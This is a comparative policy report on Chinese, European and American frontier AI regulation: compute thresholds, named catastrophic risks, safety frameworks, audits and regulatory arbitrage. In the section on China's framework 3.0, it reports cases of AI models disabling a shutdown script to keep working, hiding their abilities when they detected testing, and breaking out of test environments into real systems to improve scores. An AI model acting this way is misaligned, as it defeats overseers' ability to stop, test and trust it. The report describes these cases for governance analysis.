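# Convergence and Regulatory Arbitrage in Chinese, European and American Rules for Frontier AI

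## The three sets of rules, and what convergence and arbitrage mean

Frontier AI regulation is the law and official guidance that governs the developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. This report compares three sets of these rules as they stand in December 2026: the European Union's AI Act; the laws of California, New York and Illinois; and China's combination of binding regulations and voluntary national guidance. All three address some of the same extreme dangers, including AI-driven cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. They differ in their triggers (the facts that bring a developer or model under a rule), their reach (the developers, models and activities the rule then covers) and their legal force.

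The first question is how far the rules are converging, or becoming alike. The second is whether a developer can engage in regulatory arbitrage by arranging its work so that a stricter rule does not apply, then continuing the same work.

### Training compute

Several of these rules use training compute as a trigger. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Chip speed is measured in operations per second, which has a nearly identical abbreviation, and specialists still confuse the two. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, spells out FLOPs as operations "per second" when discussing thresholds that the statutes express as totals. Training compute equals the speed of each chip multiplied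 by the number of chips and the training time. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold for its strictest duties (10²⁵) but below California's threshold (10²⁶).

Lawmakers like compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. California also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot keep a model under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Still, compute is only a proxy for capability. When Governor Gavin Newsom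 vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models could prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

### The European Union

The AI Act is binding law in all EU member states. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts have taken effect in phases since (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having systemic risk, have four more duties by CSIS's count: to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model.

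The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, nearly 1,000 participants helped to draft the Code, which came out on 10 July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Complying with the Act is compulsory, so a company that declines to sign has to show compliance some other way. Most of the relevant providers have signed, the European Commission reports. (A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories. News reports sometimes call it simply the AI Act's voluntary code, and its numbers have no bearing on frontier models.)

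The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The date had been in some doubt because the EU was delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or built into medical devices, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during negotiations that the package did not change the powers over general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists postponements only for high-risk systems.

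The AI Office, the Commission's unit for this work, can now demand information, demand access to a model in order to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Office says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and will use formal powers where these do not suffice. It soon used the mildest of those powers, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The Office may not have enough staff to go much further. Lawfare cites a study by Pour Demain that judged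 its projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### The United States

Congress has passed no statute on frontier models. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills. The Trump administration wants a light federal law that would preempt, or displace, state rules. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI model development. The Senate had earlier voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The states' rules remain in force for now because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

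At the US federal level, testing before release is voluntary. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to examine models before they are released to the public. The White House briefly considered a firmer approach in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model with a reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The June order created only a voluntary scheme for early government access. The government also has other tools, such as the export control directive it used on 12 June, according to CSIS, to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable.

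Binding duties to manage frontier risks therefore come from the states, and the three state laws share most of their wording. Each defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Each requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks the developer tests for, the results that would require action and what the developer will then do. Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The duty to follow the framework gives these laws their force because it lets a state enforce a developer's own promises. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer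 that departs from its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Only one of the three state laws, California's SB 53, is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025); CSIS gives a date one year too late. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature then rewrote it, replacing a start 90 days after enactment with a fixed date, which the state's official code now gives as 1 January 2027 for the whole article. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law's whistleblower protection and its duty to file a disclosure statement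 with the state start on 1 January 2027, and that its safety framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028.

The largest difference between the three states is that only Illinois will require large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, also sets a 72-hour deadline. All three shorten the deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

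### China

China has no general AI statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has led the development of binding rules for one type of service at a time. The University of Turku's account lists provisions on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media from 2022 and 2023, then the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which seven departments issued jointly, and a September 2025 rule on labelling AI-generated content. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China, not to models that a company uses only for research or for its own staff. Providers of covered services may have to file their algorithms with the authorities, and local regulators have acted against services that failed to do so.

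Two newer measures are broader. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026, brought AI into national legislation for the first time and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. In April 2026, ten departments issued a trial guideline that requires AI organisations to set up internal ethics committees. High-risk work, such as work on systems that make autonomous decisions where safety is critical, must also go through an expert review organised by the government. Neither measure requires anyone to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

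The extreme dangers appear most plainly in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which has no legal force. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the regulator's guidance and released it in September 2026, after versions in 2024 and 2025. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in use and those that spill over into society, and recommends technical and managerial responses. Its preface describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and treats the possibility that this will exceed human foresight and control as something to watch. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control. It also calls for work on common rules for catastrophic AI risk, though the same paragraph makes promoting AI innovation the first priority.

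China may make more of this binding law. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The announcement does not bind developers, and until China passes such a law, its fullest treatment of frontier risk remains advice.

### Three grades of convergence

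Whether these systems are converging depends a good deal on what one compares. Lawyers disagree even about the three American statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard, since developers will operate in those states anyway. Levi and colleagues, at another law firm, see an emerging patchwork. The disagreement shrinks when one compares separately the risks that rules name, the duties they impose, and what developers do.

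Convergence in the risks named is the weakest grade and the easiest to reach. It exists when official documents in several places list the same danger, as those from the Commission, California's legislature and TC260 all do with loss of control. Governments that describe a danger in similar terms can at least discuss it, but naming the danger does not by itself require developers to do anything.

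Convergence in duties requires more, because two governments must oblige developers to do the same thing. CSIS found a fair amount of this when it compared nine frameworks. Four measures recurred (a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation), but the frameworks differed on which models and harms they covered. The nine are six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, a set of company commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic. None is Chinese, so the comparison is good evidence about Europe and America but not about China, and CSIS is too generous in calling the result an emerging global baseline.

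Shared vocabulary can also make duties look closer than they are. The second part of the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* names transparency as a common thread in all three systems. That is fair for AI-generated content, since the EU and China both require labels, but much less so for frontier risk. In California, transparency means that a developer publishes its safety framework, while in China it largely means that a company files its algorithm with a regulator and labels its output. A developer could meet the Chinese requirements without writing down what it would do if it found that a model could help build a weapon.

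Convergence in conduct matters most for safety, and it doesn't always follow convergence in law. Developers may behave alike with no law requiring it. SB 53's findings state that the major companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS observes that the state bills which became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. Where a statute copies what companies already do, later similarity between the companies is poor evidence that the statute caused it. CSIS also doubts that Europe exported its rules to America, and attributes the resemblance to the same few companies, academics and civil society groups taking part in both processes at once. Developers may also share a duty but fulfil it very unevenly. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities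 linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

### When avoidance counts as arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage happens only when rules differ, an activity can escape the stricter rules, and the activity then continues with the same benefits and risks.

Convergence affects the first condition, but only some convergence helps. If two governments name the same danger but only one imposes a duty, a developer can still gain from operating under the more lenient one. Matching duties remove most of that gain, provided that their triggers also match. A developer whose model counts as frontier under EU rules but falls below California's threshold faces different rules in the two places, however similar the written duties are.

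Many apparent loopholes fail the second condition. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York ...", so it would still apply to a developer that closed its Manhattan office but kept serving customers in the city. China's Interim Measures leave more room for arbitrage. A company could build a highly capable model, never offer it to the public, and use it for its own research. The rules on public services would not apply, but the company would still get much of the model's value, and any danger the model posed inside the company would remain. That would be arbitrage if avoiding the rules was a reason for the arrangement.

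Three other responses to regulation resemble this one and differ in a single respect each.

- **Lawful exit** gives up the benefit. A developer that stops offering a model in the EU because of the AI Act loses its European customers.
- **Non-compliance** leaves the rule in place and breaks it. The Chinese services that went online without filing had escaped nothing, which is why regulators could act against them.
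- **Lobbying** changes the rule for everybody. An early version of the RAISE Act made third-party evaluation compulsory; CSIS reports fierce opposition, and the signed text dropped the requirement. Developers then had one duty fewer and no need to rearrange anything.

The boundary between arbitrage and exit is the least clear. Some frontier risks cross borders, so a model that a developer withdraws from Europe but keeps running elsewhere could still be used in a cyberattack on a European hospital. Europe would lose access to the product but still face some of the danger. Such a case meets the third condition for the risks but only partly for the benefits. How close it comes to arbitrage depends on how much the developer gave up by leaving.

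Motive is the hardest part of regulatory arbitrage to establish. Companies choose where to train and release models for many reasons, including electricity, chips, staff and customers, and any of these may explain why a project ended up under lighter rules. Reading the law is enough to show that a developer could take advantage of a difference in rules, but showing that it did so also requires evidence that the difference affected its decision.

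## The dangers all three systems name

Agreement about which risks matter is the easiest grade of convergence to check, since anyone can compare the documents. Four dangers recur in them: CBRN misuse, loss of control, large-scale cyberattack, and harmful manipulation of what people believe or do. CBRN misuse means using AI to help make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. European and Chinese documents cover all four dangers in some form, while the American state laws cover all but manipulation.

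### The wording side by side

The EU's Code of Practice lists four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. California's SB 53 lists dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk, which New York and Illinois largely share. China's list is the risk classification in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The table quotes version 3.0 in translation unless it gives another version number. The Chinese entry on weapons follows the account of version 1.0 in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

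| Danger | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of such a weapon | Access to knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons (version 1.0) |
| Cyberattack | "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including on critical infrastructure | A cyberattack by the model with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | AI "greatly lowers the technical threshold" for attackers; agents also attack on their own |
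| Loss of control | People can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | AI may "escape human control"; models deceive testers or refuse instructions |
| Harmful manipulation | "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" | Not included | "Cognitive warfare" (version 1.0); "emotional dependence and manipulation" by robots |

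All three systems list cyberattack as a danger, but they cover different cases. In California an attack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. A criminal who uses a model to find weaknesses in a hospital's network, then directs the break-in step by step, falls outside that clause however much damage follows. The Code covers this case because it counts help given to attackers. TC260 covers both people who launch complex attacks by typing instructions in ordinary language and AI agents that attack a system, without being told to, during a legitimate task.

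California also sets a numerical threshold of harm for every danger. A model that evades its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the evasion could contribute to casualties or damage above that threshold. The Code's description of loss of control has no such minimum.

The three systems have little common ground on manipulation. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security policy centre, counts large-scale persuasion among four risks that "nobody disputes". California's legislature did not include it. The Chinese documents do, but they describe different problems from those in the European document. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covered propaganda and interference in other countries' affairs, while the passage in version 3.0 is about people who grow attached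 to a companion or care robot.

### What version 3.0 added

TC260's treatment of loss of control has become more concrete with each version. Version 1.0 treated it as a distant possibility. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, version 1.0 stated that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself, became self-aware and sought power. Version 2.0 added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

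The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Version 2.0 also focuses much more on open-source models, which Chinese developers were releasing in large numbers, and discusses catastrophic risks in more depth. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, identifies risk grading as another major change.

Version 3.0 describes some of these dangers as already happening. Its preface does this for self-improving AI, and a boxed passage describes behaviour that the industry has reported. One model rewrote or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user told it to shut down. Others detected that they were being tested and hid what they could do. Some broke out of their test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 names no company, but the last case fits the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI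 agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt models and to trust safety tests.

The other large addition concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and email accounts. Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that this was needed because models have moved from answering questions to performing tasks, and their online actions now affect the physical world. The classification lists agents under their own heading. An attacker may hijack an agent's credentials or tamper with its tools, and an agent may misread its goal or act on a corrupted memory. The longest of the framework's three appendices covers managing agents' risks.

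Another appendix sets out the framework's principles for grading a risk by the setting in which people use the AI, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use, then matching the response to the grade. GCSP says TC260 has a special tier for models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations, which would put China close to California. But training compute is not one of the three measures in the principles, so that claim needs better support.

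### One dangerous finding under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer tests a new model by asking people with no training in biology written questions about producing a dangerous pathogen. Those who use only the internet get 20% right, and those who also use the model get 55%. Trained virologists get 70%. These numbers are invented, but developers do run such comparisons, and specialists call the gain from using the model "uplift". Making the pathogen would be a crime in Europe, America or China, but the three systems differ in what they require of the developer beforehand.

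In the EU the developer must test for this result, because the AI Act requires it to evaluate its model and signing the Code commits it to assessing CBRN misuse specifically. The Code sets no pass mark, so the developer normally defines tiers of risk by what a model can do and explains which it considers acceptable. It would struggle to argue that a jump from 20% to 55% does not significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors. If it judges the risk unacceptable, the Code requires it to reduce the risk before proceeding. It must also report its evaluation and reasoning to the AI Office, which can challenge its judgement and order further measures.

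A large developer in California also has to describe, in its safety framework, how it assesses whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It too sets its own threshold, but the statutory definition gives it more leeway. The volunteers who used the model still did worse than the virologists, so the developer could argue that the model's help fell short of "expert-level assistance". It could also rely on an exception for information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

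The consequences in California depend largely on the developer's own commitments. If its framework commits it to extra safeguards at this level of risk, the state can enforce that commitment, but SB 53 itself does not forbid the release. The developer must summarise its assessment in the report it publishes with the model, and it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about the risk. The 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents would not apply, because a worrying test score is not an incident under the statute.

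In China the developer could have skipped the test. The binding rules for public AI services deal mainly with filing, content and labels, and none specifically requires testing whether a model can help with pathogens. If the developer ran the test and followed Framework 3.0, it would grade the risk by the model's setting, level of intelligence and scale of use. Only the level of intelligence comes close to what the test measured, and a model with few users would presumably rate low on scale.

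The framework doesn't require the developer to act on the grade. Wen describes the framework as a benchmark that regulators may follow, so officials could still put pressure on a company that ignored the grade. The company's ethics committee might also take the matter up, or send it to expert review as high-risk work. China's guidelines for responding to AI emergencies sort incidents by severity but barely mention frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation.

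### How much the overlap shows

The American and European parts of this example fit the pattern that CSIS found, in which the frameworks agree on how to govern a model but differ on which businesses have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how much harm is catastrophic. All the American bills cover CBRN misuse, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control, and most also cover loss of control. The EU adds risks to society, such as manipulation and violations of rights, and counts disruption of infrastructure and damage to the environment as harms.

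The pattern is reversed in China, where TC260's list of dangers overlaps a good deal with the Western ones but there are no binding rules for dealing with them. Adding more shared dangers to the list would therefore do little to bring China's system closer to the other two, and a duty to test for even one of them would do more.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between American and Chinese documents. It analysed 44 documents collected in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and papers released with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages coded each document line by line for the risks and approaches to governance it discussed. Two authors then independently rated each overlap as strong, moderate or weak, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. The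 overlap was at least moderate for every major category of risk except privacy, and it was strong on, for example, the lack of transparency for users.

That result is encouraging, but it shows less about extreme dangers than it first appears to. Transparency and reliability, two of the areas of agreement the study highlights, are qualities people want in any AI product. The study left out state laws, so it did not cover California's definition of catastrophic risk. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since withdrawn. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they relied on expert judgement and discussion instead of a formal measure of agreement between coders. They were looking for topics the two governments could usefully discuss, and a moderate overlap is enough for that. It is much weaker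 evidence that the two governments would set the same limits.

Statements by China's leaders are better evidence that China sees loss of control as a danger. At a forum in Dalian in June 2026, Premier Li Qiang warned of humanity "losing control" if governments delayed regulation, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). In July, President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he raised the subject again at the White House on 24 September, while President Trump resisted curbs on the technology. China and the United States had both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. Chinese and Western scientists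 have agreed on more specific red lines in unofficial talks.

Officials in China do act on speeches about AI risk. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute, includes Xi's July remarks about preventing loss of control. Two months later, TC260 used nearly the same language in Framework 3.0, whose principle on loss of control ends with the aim of keeping AI always under human control. The regulator had already begun to turn the concern into practical instructions. In May it issued joint guidelines on AI agents that, according to The Straits Times, require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

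Because Xi's speech and the framework match so closely, they are not two independent pieces of evidence. Similar lists from different countries may not be independent either. An expert quoted in China Daily described version 2.0 as "further aligning with international norms", and the European and American rules had contributors in common. When officials borrow from one another's lists, the resemblance makes it easier for them to talk, but it does not show that each government reached its own conclusion about the danger.

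There is also good reason to doubt that Chinese regulators give these dangers as much attention as the documents imply. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the July conference in Shanghai, where Graylin's contacts close to the regulators explained that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, which involves making sure that AI output complies with state content rules and avoids politically sensitive subjects. Attention to CBRN misuse was "comparatively thin", and loss of control was largely absent from AI companies' priorities, though some safety institutions were taking more interest. These are one visitor's conversations, but other observers give similar accounts. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* found in May that people in the field were thinking mainly about American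 chip restrictions, model filing and content compliance.

Chinese official documents also differ in which dangers they emphasize. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a think tank under the industry ministry ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, and that a government white paper on arms control mentioned the risk of AI misuse for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. A developer or foreign diplomat who read only Framework 3.0 would get a misleading picture of what the state as a whole considers urgent.

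The two countries also see each other as a source of danger. Framework 3.0 lists as a safety risk the use of export controls by "individual countries" to cut off supplies of chips and software, plainly a reference to the United States. In September, China's state security minister warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos threatened China's critical infrastructure. Washington and Beijing can therefore both list cyberattack as a danger while each worries mainly about an attack from the other.

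Beijing may not have settled its position. In May 2026, a speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that officials had not yet made up their minds about it. By September, two months after Graylin found so little interest in biological misuse, China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, according to the headline of a brief published that month in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

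## The duty to publish a safety framework

Europe and the three American states address the dangers they name mainly by requiring developers to write a safety framework. Because each developer writes its own, the strength of the duty depends on what the framework must contain, who can read it and whether anyone outside the company checks it.

### What a framework contains

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, and New York and Illinois use almost the same list. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for similar but more detailed contents. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023 and rewritten in April 2025, is an example of how a developer addresses these topics.

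A developer first chooses which risks its framework will cover. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three dangerous abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI's own improvement. The law limits this choice somewhat. An American framework must address catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, and a signatory of the Code must assess the Code's four listed risks plus any others it finds in a structured search.

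For each risk, the developer then sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs more protection. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one, or complete the whole process without people. The Code refers to such levels as systemic risk tiers. Unlike the state laws, it also calls for a forecast of when the developer expects to have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

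Tests show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the Code, developers run light, often automated tests at chosen points during and after training, and must complete a full assessment at least before release. In the full assessment, they identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

The framework also ties safeguards to the thresholds. Under OpenAI's 2025 version, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's controls. The state laws require developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. The Code's security commitment sensibly exempts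 any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

Someone has to decide what to do when a test result is worrying. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. SB 53 requires only "internal governance practices" that ensure the framework is carried out. The Code requires the developer to allocate responsibility across the organisation and to state whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to proceed.

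Developers must also update their frameworks as models change. The three states require a review at least once a year. The Code sets a similar interval but requires an earlier review after certain events, including a serious incident or near miss that casts doubt on the developer's safeguards, even if it involved another company's similar model. The Code also requires each new version to include a log of what changed and why.

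### From company practice to legal duty

Anthropic published the first well-known framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's. No law required either document. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had kept to them.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments made this practice a shared promise. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to twenty, including some Chinese firms. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how the company had chosen them and give examples.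 "In the extreme", a company that could not keep the risk below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all.

The promise was weak in several ways. Companies could withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in judging their safety, which left outside involvement optional. The commitments set no penalty for companies that broke them.

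Europe's Code followed in July 2025 and California's law, SB 53, on 29 September. An analysis by the California State Assembly says SB 53 tries to implement the recommendations of a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, and calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor did not sign the final amendments until 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois came last, with votes of 52 to 5 in its Senate and 110 to 0 in its House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

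| Instrument | Must a framework exist? | Who sees it? | Must the developer follow it? | Do outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, 2023 | No | The public, by the company's choice | Only as a promise | By the company's choice |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Promised | The public, without sensitive details | Only as a promise | Company explains outsiders' role, if any |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Yes, for signatories | AI Office in full; the public gets summaries "as necessary" | Yes, under AI Office supervision | Outside testing of models, with exceptions |
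| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | The public, with redactions | Yes; up to $1 million per violation | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | The public, with redactions | Yes; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315, framework duty from January 2028 | Yes | The public, with redactions | Yes; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Yearly audit of compliance |

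Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) is the source for the California penalty, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the Illinois one.

In the Seoul text, the companies promised to hold back a model whose risks they could not control, but none of the three American states requires this. An earlier version of the RAISE Act did, as CSIS points out, but the legislature removed the requirement. Signatories to the Code make a version of the Seoul promise, committing to decide whether to proceed based on whether they find the risk acceptable.

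### Who reads it and who checks it

CSIS overstates the EU's requirement when it counts publication among the measures that all nine frameworks it covers share. A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it, but only has to publish summaries, and only "as necessary".

In the American states, by contrast, the developer must post its framework on its website. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the redacted text for five years, though SB 53 doesn't require it to send that text to the state.

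A European official may therefore know much more about a developer's thresholds than a Californian one, while a journalist or rival researcher would learn more from the American document. The same company can satisfy both systems, but the two forms of disclosure guard against different failures. Publication helps only if outsiders read the document and complain, while a regulator with confidential access needs staff who can judge what the developer submits.

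Requirements for outside evaluation differ just as much. The Code calls for independent evaluators to test the model itself. CSIS reports exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe and for providers that cannot find suitable experts. Companies argued that even this requirement went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the drafting group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

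Illinois requires an audit of the developer's compliance with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must report on whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

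If a developer commits in its framework to ten expert tests before release but runs only six, an Illinois auditor should catch the shortfall. If the developer commits to only two tests and runs both, the auditor could report full compliance, even if two tests are too few to assess the model well. A European evaluator might find a dangerous ability that those two tests missed, but would not necessarily find out whether the developer had followed its own procedures.

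California legislators also added audits to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed them before final passage. The law only requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties and disclose the extent to which they used them. Audits may still spread. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license organisations to audit large developers, and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme.

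### Why the texts resemble each other

The three state laws are similar because legislators copied from other states. Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York then replaced its own definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. New York's legislative findings also repeat California's sentence about companies having already made frameworks an industry best practice, with only a few words changed. Latham & Watkins considers the Illinois act "modeled substantially" on the other two. Because the laws share a source, their similarity is weak evidence that the three legislatures reached the same conclusion separately.

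The resemblance between the American laws and the European Code is harder to explain. One possible explanation is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. The Code's drafters hoped for something like it, and in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* they called their work a possible "starting point for global standards". When the Code appeared, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that it might indicate which norms would shape expectations worldwide.

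The dates suggest that the duty did not originate in the Brussels effect. SB 1047 required a written safety protocol, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, shortly before the chairs began drafting the Code. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act a month before the Code was final. The AI Act is older than both American laws, but it states its duties for frontier models so broadly that nobody could have copied a framework from it. The Code could still have had some influence on SB 53, because it went through several drafts while the bill was before the California legislature. The Code may also come to influence how companies outside Europe behave, but that would not explain the wording of SB 53.

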